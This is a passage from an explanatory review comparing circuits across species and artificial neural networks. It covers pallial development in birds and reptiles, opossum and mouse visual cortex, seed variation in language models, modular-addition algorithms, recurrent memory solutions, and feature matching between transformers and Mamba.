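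The cells that receive thalamic signals form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but form after other cells in the mouse's neocortex. The ridge also develops from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the neocortex does. Inhibitory neurons were again similar across species, but excitatory neurons matured into different types. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that similar functional demands produced similar circuits independently.

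This is good evidence against equating the ridge with the neocortex. It is weaker evidence against equating the dorsal cortex with it, since the dorsal cortex and the neocortex develop from the same part of the embryonic pallium. In geckos, the circuit in this upper part forms in a sequence like the mammalian one, while the lower circuit develops like the chick's ridge.

The argument also relies on the assumption that homologous circuits must develop similarly. The chick's hyperpallium, which includes the Wulst, develops from the dorsal pallium too, but its cells form in an order not seen in the mouse's neocortex or the chick's own ridge. If the hyperpallium and the gecko's dorsal cortex descend from the same ancestral area, as in a standard model of the pallium, then the order of development must have changed in at least one lineage, and different timing would be weak evidence against homology.

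Brain structure also varies among reptiles. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues, 2026) compares the red-eared slider, the turtle species used by Becker and colleagues, with the Madagascar ground gecko. Both have medial and lateral cortices, a dorsal ventricular ridge, and a dorsal cortex with two divisions marked by different genes. But a thickened part of the pallium beside the dorsal cortex runs from front to back in the turtle and is confined to the front in the gecko.

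The difference could matter for vision, because thalamic fibres pass through this thickening on their way to the turtle's dorsal cortex. Turtles may therefore be a poor guide to how the dorsal cortex works in geckos. Jiménez and colleagues also found no sign in turtle embryos of the intermediate dividing cells that help increase the number of neurons in the mammalian neocortex. A later increase in neuron production could have allowed new cell types to evolve in early mammals, but the comparison doesn't show that it did.

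### Opossums and mice

Cell types can differ a great deal between species, even within V1. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2026), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization*, measured RNA in 32,764 cell nuclei from V1 of two grey short-tailed opossums and compared them with nuclei from mouse V1. The opossum, like the wallaby, is a marsupial.

Most broad classes of cells in mice and opossums had a counterpart in the other species, and the main classes of excitatory cells occurred in nearly the same proportions. The poorest matches were among excitatory cells that send their fibres to other parts of the cortex. In mice, such cells in layers 2 and 3 differ clearly from those in layer 5. In opossums, the corresponding groups form a continuum, and neither clearly matches a mouse group. The layer 4 cells that receive thalamic input matched well.

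The mix of inhibitory neurons also differed. Cells containing the protein parvalbumin made up nearly 50% of them in the opossum and about 35% in the mouse. These cells typically respond to early signals from the thalamus and other cortical cells. In the mouse, a larger share of inhibitory neurons were types driven by later feedback from higher cortical areas. The two cortices may therefore handle the same input differently, but the study compared RNA and anatomy, not visual responses.

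Comparing one marsupial with one rodent can't show which lineage changed. Gorzek and Trachtenberg stress that opossums aren't stand-ins for early mammals, for the same reason that turtles aren't stand-ins for early reptiles.

### How well do cell types predict features?

Shared inhibitory cells don't guarantee shared tuning. Turtles and mice inherited the same main classes of inhibitory cells, but only the mouse is known to have edge-tuned cells in its visual cortex. Shared tuning also doesn't seem to require closely matched excitatory cells in the upper layers. Marsupials and placental mammals both have edge-tuned cells in V1, even though the upper-layer excitatory cells of opossums and mice match poorly.

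Layer 4 looks more promising because its cells match well between opossums and mice, while one of its marker genes gives no detectable signal in turtles. A cell type specialised for receiving thalamic input may have helped mammals build small, orderly receptive fields in the cortex. But such cells can't be a general requirement for edge tuning, because edge-tuned cells also occur in the retina and the archerfish's tectum, which have no layer 4.

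In the one direct test in turtle cortex, cell type predicted visual responses poorly. Crockett and colleagues injected current into 225 pyramidal cells and measured 14 electrical properties, which separated the cells into two types. The two types responded indistinguishably to flashes of light on the retina. Responses varied greatly from one flash to the next, apparently because of activity in the surrounding network. But the flashes covered the whole retina, so the experiment couldn't have revealed differences in tuning to position or edge angle.

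The turtle's wiring explains its lack of edge tuning more directly than its cell types do. A fibre that contacts cells all along its path gives widely separated neurons similar input, while the point-to-point connections of mammals give each neuron input from a small part of the scene. New cell types may have helped to create these point-to-point connections, so the two explanations aren't entirely separate. To test them separately, researchers could look for a reptile with turtle-like cortical cells but more precise thalamic connections. If its cortical cells were tuned to edges, the neocortex's new excitatory types would not be essential for edge tuning.

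## Random starting points: one design, one task, several solutions

Researchers can easily retrain an artificial network, but they can't rerun evolution to see whether the turtle's cortex would again lack edge-tuned cells. If they keep the network's architecture, data and objective fixed and change only the seed, any differences in the results must come from chance, usually in the initial weights or the order of the training examples.

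### Same solution or different solution?

Suppose a network with one input x and two units has to learn the size of x regardless of its sign. One solution is

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

For x = −0.5, the units respond with 0 and 0.5, and the output y is 0.5. Another seed might produce the same two units in the opposite order. The output would be identical for every x, but the two networks' first units would have a correlation of −0.6 over inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Any hidden layer allows this kind of reordering.

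Rotation is more restricted. The input weights of the two units are 1 and −1, and rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives √2 and 0, so the network no longer responds to negative x. Because the max breaks the symmetry, a network can rotate its axes freely only where no step like the max intervenes and the next set of weights can undo the rotation. The main channel between the layers of a language model roughly meets these conditions, which fits the apparently random rotations that McCann found between copies of Pythia.

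Now consider a third network:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), y = 2h₁ + h₂ − 1

This network also gives the right answer for every x between −1 and 1, so it has the same loss as the first network if all the training data lie in that range. But no reordering or rotation turns one into the other, and at x = 3 the first gives 3 while this one gives 5.

Larger networks can also differ in this deeper way. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small language models trained to match brackets. Most of them depended on the second layer's attention, but the model from one random seed reached comparable accuracy using the first layer's attention instead.

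### How much recurs in language models

An early estimate of the share of single units that recur was very low. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each unit in one copy, they found the best-correlated unit in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the units of each layer, and counted a unit as recurring if the average difference exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) recurred, compared with about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

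The recurring units often had a clear meaning. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled cut-off, and the choice matters a great deal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small GPT-2 through training and found that the share rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. With a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the final share would have been 11.33%, and with 0.6 it would have been 2.41%. (They counted matches separately for each pair of models, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.2%.)

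Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing the recurring units changed the model's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others, about 94% of the units, changed them very little. This would be a remarkable result, and somebody should repeat the experiment before concluding that the predictions depend almost entirely on the recurring 6%.

Copies may have learned the same features even when few of their units match, since they may use different axes for those features. Comparing attention heads avoids part of this problem, because a head's pattern shows how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the tokens are the same in every copy. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs, with 50 copies of most and 5 of the largest, and looked for each head's best match in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer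 design, the average similarity between matched heads' patterns was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth.

The 0.70 similarity score is hard to interpret because the study gives no shuffled baseline. Similarity also fell as the test prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In a very short prompt, a head has few tokens to attend to, so even unrelated heads should look somewhat alike. The dip in the middle layers is more informative than the score, and it appeared in most of the deeper designs. The residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, was more alike across copies than the heads were, but the researchers measured it with CKA, which ignores rotation, so the two scores aren't on the same scale.

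The training method also affects the variation. When Bali and colleagues switched to a version that steadily shrinks the weights, heads in the deeper models became more alike, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text.

Language models trained from different random seeds make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that predictions grow more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, and then, in larger models, slowly more alike again. The models agree sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds and found the same large-scale internal arrangement of tokens in each model. A cluster of spacing tokens formed in all four, but only two had tokens break away from the main body as the cluster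 developed.

If two models make different predictions, some of their internal differences may reflect those predictions. A small task that every network solves perfectly gives a cleaner comparison.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number n, called the modulus. With n = 7, for example, 3 + 6 gives 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a method that earlier researchers had found in a small transformer, the standard design for language models. They call it the clock because it adds numbers as angles on a dial.

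The network first turns each number a into a point on a circle:

E_a = (cos(2πka/n), sin(2πka/n))

The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the wave repeats as a runs through all n numbers. With n = 7 and k = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78).

The next step adds the two angles x and y, using

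cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives (−0.22, 0.97), which lies at 102.9 degrees, exactly where the number 2 sits. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

and chooses the highest. The scores for 3 + 6 are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
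| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone puts the right answer ahead by only 0.38, but the two together put it ahead by 1.60 because they give high scores to different wrong answers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number is in both groups. In the table, the first wave favours 1, 2 and 3, the second favours 5, 2 and 6, and only 2 is in both groups. The groups are approximate, since a wave also partly favours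 neighbouring numbers on its circle.

A network needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for the right answer to lead its rivals by a given margin grows only logarithmically with n. For at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every rival by more than a tenth of the maximum score, their formula shows that five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and seven for n = 590. They also found that the number of frequencies learned by networks with one to four layers grew roughly logarithmically with n.

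### Why the seed picks the frequencies

The frequencies a network uses vary with the random seed. One network that Zhong and colleagues trained with n = 59 relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Its accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept all three.

When n is prime, the task itself favors no frequency over another. Doubling every number in the example, again keeping remainders after division by 7, turns 3 + 6 = 2 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is still true, but it changes the frequency of a wave that went round once. The network starts with random points for all the numbers, so the original labels and the doubled ones are interchangeable. Only the random choices in training can therefore lead the network to one frequency rather than another.

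This argument doesn't cover every frequency when n isn't prime. With n = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, and no relabelling of this kind turns it into a wave of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with n = 66 tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66. The task can therefore make some solutions more likely without determining which one a network learns from a given seed.

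### The clock and the pizza

The clock has to multiply coordinates. A transformer can do this with attention, but units that only add up their inputs and apply max can't do it directly. Zhong and colleagues therefore also trained transformers whose attention always weighted both numbers equally. These networks learned a different method, which the researchers named the pizza. It starts with the same circle but averages the two points:

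(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(πk(a − b)/n) × (cos(πk(a + b)/n), sin(πk(a + b)/n))

For 3 and 6 with k = 1, the average is (−0.14, −0.17), at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of the number 2. Absolute values are enough to approximate the doubling, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly follows cos 2t. A pair of units can compute an absolute value, as in the first example of this section.

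*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes the resulting score as

|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6. The pizza also gives the right answer a score of 1 for 1 + 1, but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. A network can make up for this by using another frequency as well. With k = 2, the pizza gives the right answer to 3 + 6 a score of 0.90.

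Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be low for a network using the pizza method. It was 0.17 in a network with fixed attention and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

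When the researchers gradually mixed ordinary attention into the fixed kind, networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched. Architecture therefore largely determines which method a network learns, though according to the paper the initial weights also matter. Some networks may use both methods at once, on different circles. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers on circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has explained those networks as fully.

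In late 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They start from the finding that a typical unit in the first layer after attention receives the input

cos(2πka/n + φ_L) + cos(2πkb/n + φ_R)

where φ_L and φ_R shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal in every unit, the activity of the whole group of units with frequency k depends only on the sum E_a + E_b, which fills a disc. This is the pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the activity keeps the two angles separate and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A true clock would have added the angles already and would produce a circle, which neither case allows.

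The team then examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the group of units the team examined, and the points formed a disc. The team also trained several hundred new networks and recorded which pair of numbers excited each unit most. By their measure of distance between these sets of results, networks with ordinary and fixed attention were only 0.024 apart, while a simpler network that just added the two points was 0.10 to 0.12 from both. A fourth design, which kept the two inputs in separate slots, produced the torus.

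This is strong evidence that the clock networks don't add the angles at the step where the 2023 account said they did, but weaker evidence for a single algorithm. The two networks share a geometry in one layer, but their outputs depend on the inputs in different ways (ratios of 0.17 and 0.85). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say the torus networks use the same algorithm, because flattening a torus gives a disc. Networks are more likely to count as using the same algorithm when the definition ignores more of these differences.

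Several of the same researchers had taken a more modest position earlier that year, one that seems easier to defend. McCracken and colleagues treated the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one template, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. On this view, the template recurs across seeds and architectures, while the frequencies and the details of the arithmetic vary.

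### A common family with a varying choice

Modular addition belongs to a larger class of tasks, in which a network learns to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, for instance, because doing one rearrangement after another always gives a third. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single method for all such tasks. The network represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements:

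ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by 2πka/n, and the score comes to 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), exactly twice the clock's.

Most groups have several basic sets of matrices that would work at least partly, and these sets correspond to the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the rearrangements of five objects, changing only the seed. Most often a network learned two sets. One was usually the sign, a single number that is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other was usually a set of 4 × 4 matrices. Some networks learned different sets, or more of them, and none learned the 6 × 6 matrices.

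Matrix size doesn't fully explain which sets the networks learned. Of the two 4 × 4 sets available, they more often learned the one that performs slightly worse for a given size of weights. The researchers also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used the same general method. They call this weak universality, while strong universality would mean that every network learns the same features and circuits.

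Even the weak version is in dispute. McCracken and colleagues cite later work by Stander and colleagues, who examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions. They found circuits that sort elements into subsets instead of multiplying matrices. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, their formula accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the parts they identified with it ruined performance. The formula therefore describes what the network computes well, but different steps could produce the same scores.

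### Recurrent networks and the simplest solution

In a recurrent network, units feed their responses back to one another, so activity can continue after the input stops. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks to get ideas about how brains might solve those tasks. The method works best if different random starting points lead to different ideas, but they often lead to similar ones.

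Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to watch two noisy signals and keep a running total of whichever one a cue selected. They used ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All 40 networks learned the same solution, which had two lines of nearly stable states, one for each cue. Input moved the activity along the line and the activity stayed almost where it was left, so its position stored the total.

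To find out whether other solutions exist, they trained a further network with the objective

L + λR²

where L is the error on the task and R² is the regression score for predicting the old network's activity from the new one's. (They left out the activity that directly drives the output, since any successful network must share it.) The direction of the prediction matters. If they had penalised only the reverse score, or CKA, the new network could have kept a copy of the old solution and hidden it among irrelevant activity.

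The penalised networks solved the task with oscillations instead of storing the total along a line. Two other standard tasks also have alternatives to the usual solutions, and some of these alternatives coped better with difficult or unfamiliar conditions. So the 40 networks agreed because of how they were trained, and the task did not require them to agree. This is a serious problem for comparisons with brains, because evolution and learning in animals may favour other solutions.

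What does ordinary training favour? Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, investigated this with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The network receives a brief pulse of some size and must output that size after a delay τ. They looked for the networks that do this at the lowest cost:

E ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt + λ(‖W‖² + ‖b‖²)

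The first term is the average total activity, and the second penalises large recurrent weights W and input weights b.

If the penalty on weights is large (large λ), the best network holds the value in a single persistent pattern of activity. Ordinary training from small initial weights also finds this kind of solution. If the penalty is small, the best network passes the signal along a chain of patterns and amplifies it just in time for the output. The activity penalty can't go below τ/N in a network of N units, so longer chains can reduce activity further.

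With both costs in play, the best chain length grows roughly as

λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4)

Making the penalty on weights 10,000 times smaller would therefore make the chain about ten times as long, and doubling the delay would make it about 1.7 times as long. But a chain that amplifies a signal also amplifies noise. Networks that had to withstand noise couldn't reduce their activity as much, which ruled out the most extreme chains. Networks that combined robustness to noise with a moderate reduction in activity best reproduced recordings from a part of the mouse brain that prepares movements.

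Solutions may vary more from run to run when the task is more complicated. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms, from slow theta waves (4–7 cycles per second) to fast gamma waves (30–50 cycles per second). In every network, a separate population of units produced theta. The way the other three rhythms shared units differed between networks, as did the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms.

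The solutions to this task may have varied more because it was harder, because it gave the networks unusual freedom, or both. The objective scored only the share of the average output's power in the right frequency band, and placed no demand on any single unit. To separate difficulty from freedom, researchers would have to make one task harder while keeping the same kind of objective.

### Squirrel monkeys with and without columns

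Individuals of one species are roughly comparable to training runs of one network from different random seeds. For example, only some of the squirrel monkeys mentioned earlier have clear eye-preference columns. The others have no known visual deficit, so clear columns are apparently not necessary for normal sight in the species.

The pattern-formation equation used earlier for pinwheels suggests how small differences between individuals could have such a large effect. Its fastest-growing wave grows at rate r. If r is slightly above zero, tiny irregularities develop into a regular pattern, and if it is slightly below zero, they fade. If the corresponding rate for eye preference is close to zero in squirrel monkeys, a minor difference in wiring or early activity could decide whether an animal gets columns. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the trait varies so much without an obvious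 cause.

Unlike networks that differ only in their seed, the monkeys also differ in their genes and experience. The two hemispheres of one monkey are closer to two seeds, because they share genes and nearly all their visual history. Chance during development would be the likely cause of the variation between monkeys if columns were often clear in one hemisphere and missing in the other, while genes or experience would be more likely if the hemispheres always matched.

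## Architecture: what transformers, recurrent networks and other designs learn in common

Copies of a network that differ only in their random seed learn many different features. Evidence that architecture matters therefore requires larger differences between designs than between copies of the same design. Language models suit this test well because very different designs can learn from the same text, split into the same tokens.

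### How four designs carry information along a text

In a transformer, every token can draw directly on every earlier one. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with all the earlier keys, then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) likens a key to the word "Paris" and its value to the Eiffel Tower, which the word calls to mind. The model stores every key and value until it has finished the text, so it can access a distant word as directly as a near one, but the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

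An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design from 1997, reads one token at a time and keeps a state of fixed size:

s_t = f_t s_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here g_t is new content, and the gates f_t and i_t set how much of the old state is kept and how much new content is added. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. A third gate controls the layer's output. All three gates depend on the current token and the layer's previous output. Information from a distant token is available only if it survives every update in between.

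A state-space model such as Mamba also has a state of fixed size. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, write its update as

h_t = F_a(u_t) h_{t−1} + F_b(u_t)

and liken F_a and F_b to the gates of an LSTM. But they depend only on u_t, a blend of the current token and the three before it, and not on the state. A short convolution makes this blend before the update, so Mamba has one route for mixing neighbouring tokens and another for carrying information further. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, also combines a short convolution with a fixed-size memory.

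A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer with ordinary attention. After attention, a standard ("dense") transformer sends every token through the same large block of units, whereas a mixture-of-experts model has several smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This could change how the units divide up the features, but it shouldn't change how the model finds an earlier word.

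One of the clearest differences between designs concerns knowledge such as the fact that 48 is even, which doesn't require looking back in a text, even though one would expect the designs to differ most on tasks that require looking far back.

### Numbers that repeat every two, five and ten

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Each number is a single token in the tokeniser they used, and it has an embedding e(n), the list of numbers that represents the token before the model takes any context into account. To find periodic patterns, they computed

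F_T = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) e^(−2πin/T)

where N is the number of tokens. The power ‖F_T‖² is high if the embeddings contain a cycle that repeats every T numbers.

Every system examined had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, Mamba and other recurrent designs, and the older word-embedding methods GloVe and FastText. This is a less impressive case of universality than it looks, because the same peaks appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, so a model that had learned only how common each number is would have the peaks too.

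A stricter test is whether a linear classifier, or probe, can read the remainder of n after division by T from the embedding. Fu and colleagues scored the probes by

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. A probe that got the last digit right 55% of the time would have a κ of 0.5.

Models with 230 to 320 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. For the last digit (T = 10), κ was 0.85 in a transformer, 0.78 in Gated DeltaNet and about zero in an LSTM. Yet the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer.

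### How a peak can hide a muddle

To show how this can happen, Fu and colleagues used embeddings that consist of a single number:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

A separates numbers with different remainders, and B separates small numbers from large ones. Take T = 2, A = 1 and the numbers from 0 to 7:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) with B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
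| e(n) with B = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

At a period of 2, the Fourier sum is the total for the even numbers minus the total for the odd ones. This is −4 for both values of B, so the power is 16/8 = 2. That is a peak in both cases, because the power at the nearest other frequency is only 0.01 with B = 0.1 and 0.84 with B = 1.2.

With B = 0.1, all the even numbers lie at 0.3 or below and all the odd ones at 1 or above, so one cut separates them. With B = 1.2, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut classifies only five of the eight correctly, or 501 out of 1,000 if there were that many numbers.

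The average of the odd numbers is 1 higher than the average of the even numbers for either B. What changes is the spread around those averages. The variance between the two groups, divided by the variance within them, is 20 with B = 0.1 and 0.14 with B = 1.2. For embeddings with many dimensions, the corresponding quantity is the highest value of

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

over all directions v, where S_B describes how the group averages vary and S_W how the members of each group vary around their average. Fourier power at a period and its harmonics fixes the total variance in S_B but reveals nothing about S_W. (Without any such power the group averages coincide, so a probe that relies on differences between averages must fail.) At T = 10, the LSTM's ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's, because the variation within groups swamped the periodic signal.

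### What data, design and training each changed

Fu and colleagues then altered the training text for the transformer and kept everything else the same.

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 |
| At most eight numbers in view of one another | 0.77 |
| At most two numbers in view of one another | 0.53 |
| No number in view of another | 0.45 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 0.72 |
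| Context of 2 tokens | 0.41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 0.29 |
| Every number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The Fourier peaks remained after every change, including the last, which preserves only how often each number appears. The words around a number, other numbers nearby and a longer context all helped make the remainders readable.

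The effect of the optimiser, the rule that uses errors to adjust a network's weights, depended on the design. Switching from the Muon optimiser to the more common AdamW lowered κ from 0.85 to 0.72 in the transformer and from 0.78 to 0.70 in Gated DeltaNet, but raised it from 0.77 to 0.80 in Mamba-2. The transformer therefore had a higher κ than Mamba-2 with Muon but a lower one with AdamW, so testing only one optimiser would have led to too strong a conclusion about architecture.

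The LSTM's failure was much larger than these differences, but recurrence itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet also compress the past into a state of fixed size, and they succeeded. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ to 0.85 for telling odd from even and 0.39 for the last digit. These connections, which the other designs already had, may help because they give an embedding a more direct path through the network. Even with them, the LSTM did worse than the transformer on the last digit. The original LSTM also had only about half as many parameters outside its embeddings, so the comparison wasn't perfectly even.

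Accuracy on remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in all these models. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, but its remainder after division by 3 depends on every digit. Some larger pretrained models represent these harder remainders.

### When the tokeniser sets the problem

The tokeniser mattered most when Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. Numbers of up to nine digits take up to three tokens of three digits each. To add 512,347 and 204,825, for example, the model must get the last token from 347 + 825 = 1,172, so it writes 172 and carries 1. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, much like the modular addition described earlier. Models trained this way represented remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with either optimiser.

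When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped round. The Fourier peaks then varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. In another test, models learned to add six-digit numbers, and the remainders became readable with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit ones.

The periods a model learns also depend on the base of the number system. Remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable in a model doing addition in base 15, but none were readable in base 16. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so a model can split the task into smaller independent ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2. This explanation seems incomplete, because in base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the last digits are odd or even, and the model could have learned at least that.

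Remainders that can be read from a model's representations of numbers may help it calculate. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their text-trained transformers on addition, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. But random redrawing destroys everything a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the first model could have learned faster for other reasons.

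### Matching the features of a transformer and a Mamba

The number study compares one narrow kind of knowledge, whereas Wang and colleagues compared features in general between the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both were trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's individual units, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 entries on the output of each layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran a million tokens through both models and paired each Pythia entry with the best-correlated Mamba entry from any layer.

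They also made two comparisons within a single architecture. One matched Pythia with a Pythia trained from a different seed, and the other matched two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia.

| Pythia's entries matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Pythia from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random entries | below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

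More than 55% of Pythia's entries had a correlation above 0.7 with an entry in Mamba, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. For over 60% of entries, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best one in the other Pythia model.

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did, while the autoencoders' own noise had already lowered it by 0.194. The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers, which gave each Pythia entry twice as many candidates and so raised its best correlation by chance. The result also depends on which designs are compared. For RWKV, a recurrent design that borrows from transformers, the average was 0.61 when each Pythia entry was matched with its closest RWKV entry and 0.49 in the other direction.

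The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Features for more abstract themes tended to match less well, but this was also true between the two Pythia models. Two features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature unique to one architecture. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

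Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

### The same circuit, one token late

Models with similar features could still use them in different algorithms, so Wang and colleagues examined the well-known induction circuit. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", a language model tends to predict "Curie". *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes earlier work in which transformers with at least two layers developed special attention heads for making such predictions.

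In a transformer, a head in an early layer copies information about "Marie" to the position of "Curie". When "Marie" comes up again, a head in a later layer attends to the position that carries this information and copies that position's token, "Curie", to the output.

To trace the same behaviour in Mamba, Wang and colleagues changed one of the words, then inserted the resulting activity into chosen parts of an otherwise normal run. The state in layer 17 mattered most. The information entered that state through the short convolution, which had combined "Marie" and "Curie". Mamba then used the stored pair when "Marie" appeared again. Wang and colleagues conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm, though they acknowledge they didn't quantify how similar the circuits are.

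The transformer stores the pair at "Curie", but Mamba stores it one word later. Mamba's convolution could have combined the words at "Curie", since its window already covers both of them there. Wang and colleagues saw the same offset in a second task and don't know what causes it.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) examined a simpler version of the same problem. A small model reads a list of pairs such as A 2, C 3, F 9, D 1 and must then give the partner of C. With 32 pairs, the transformer gave the right answer a probability of 100%. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, reached 98.9% and Mamba 90.3%, while some other state-space models failed.

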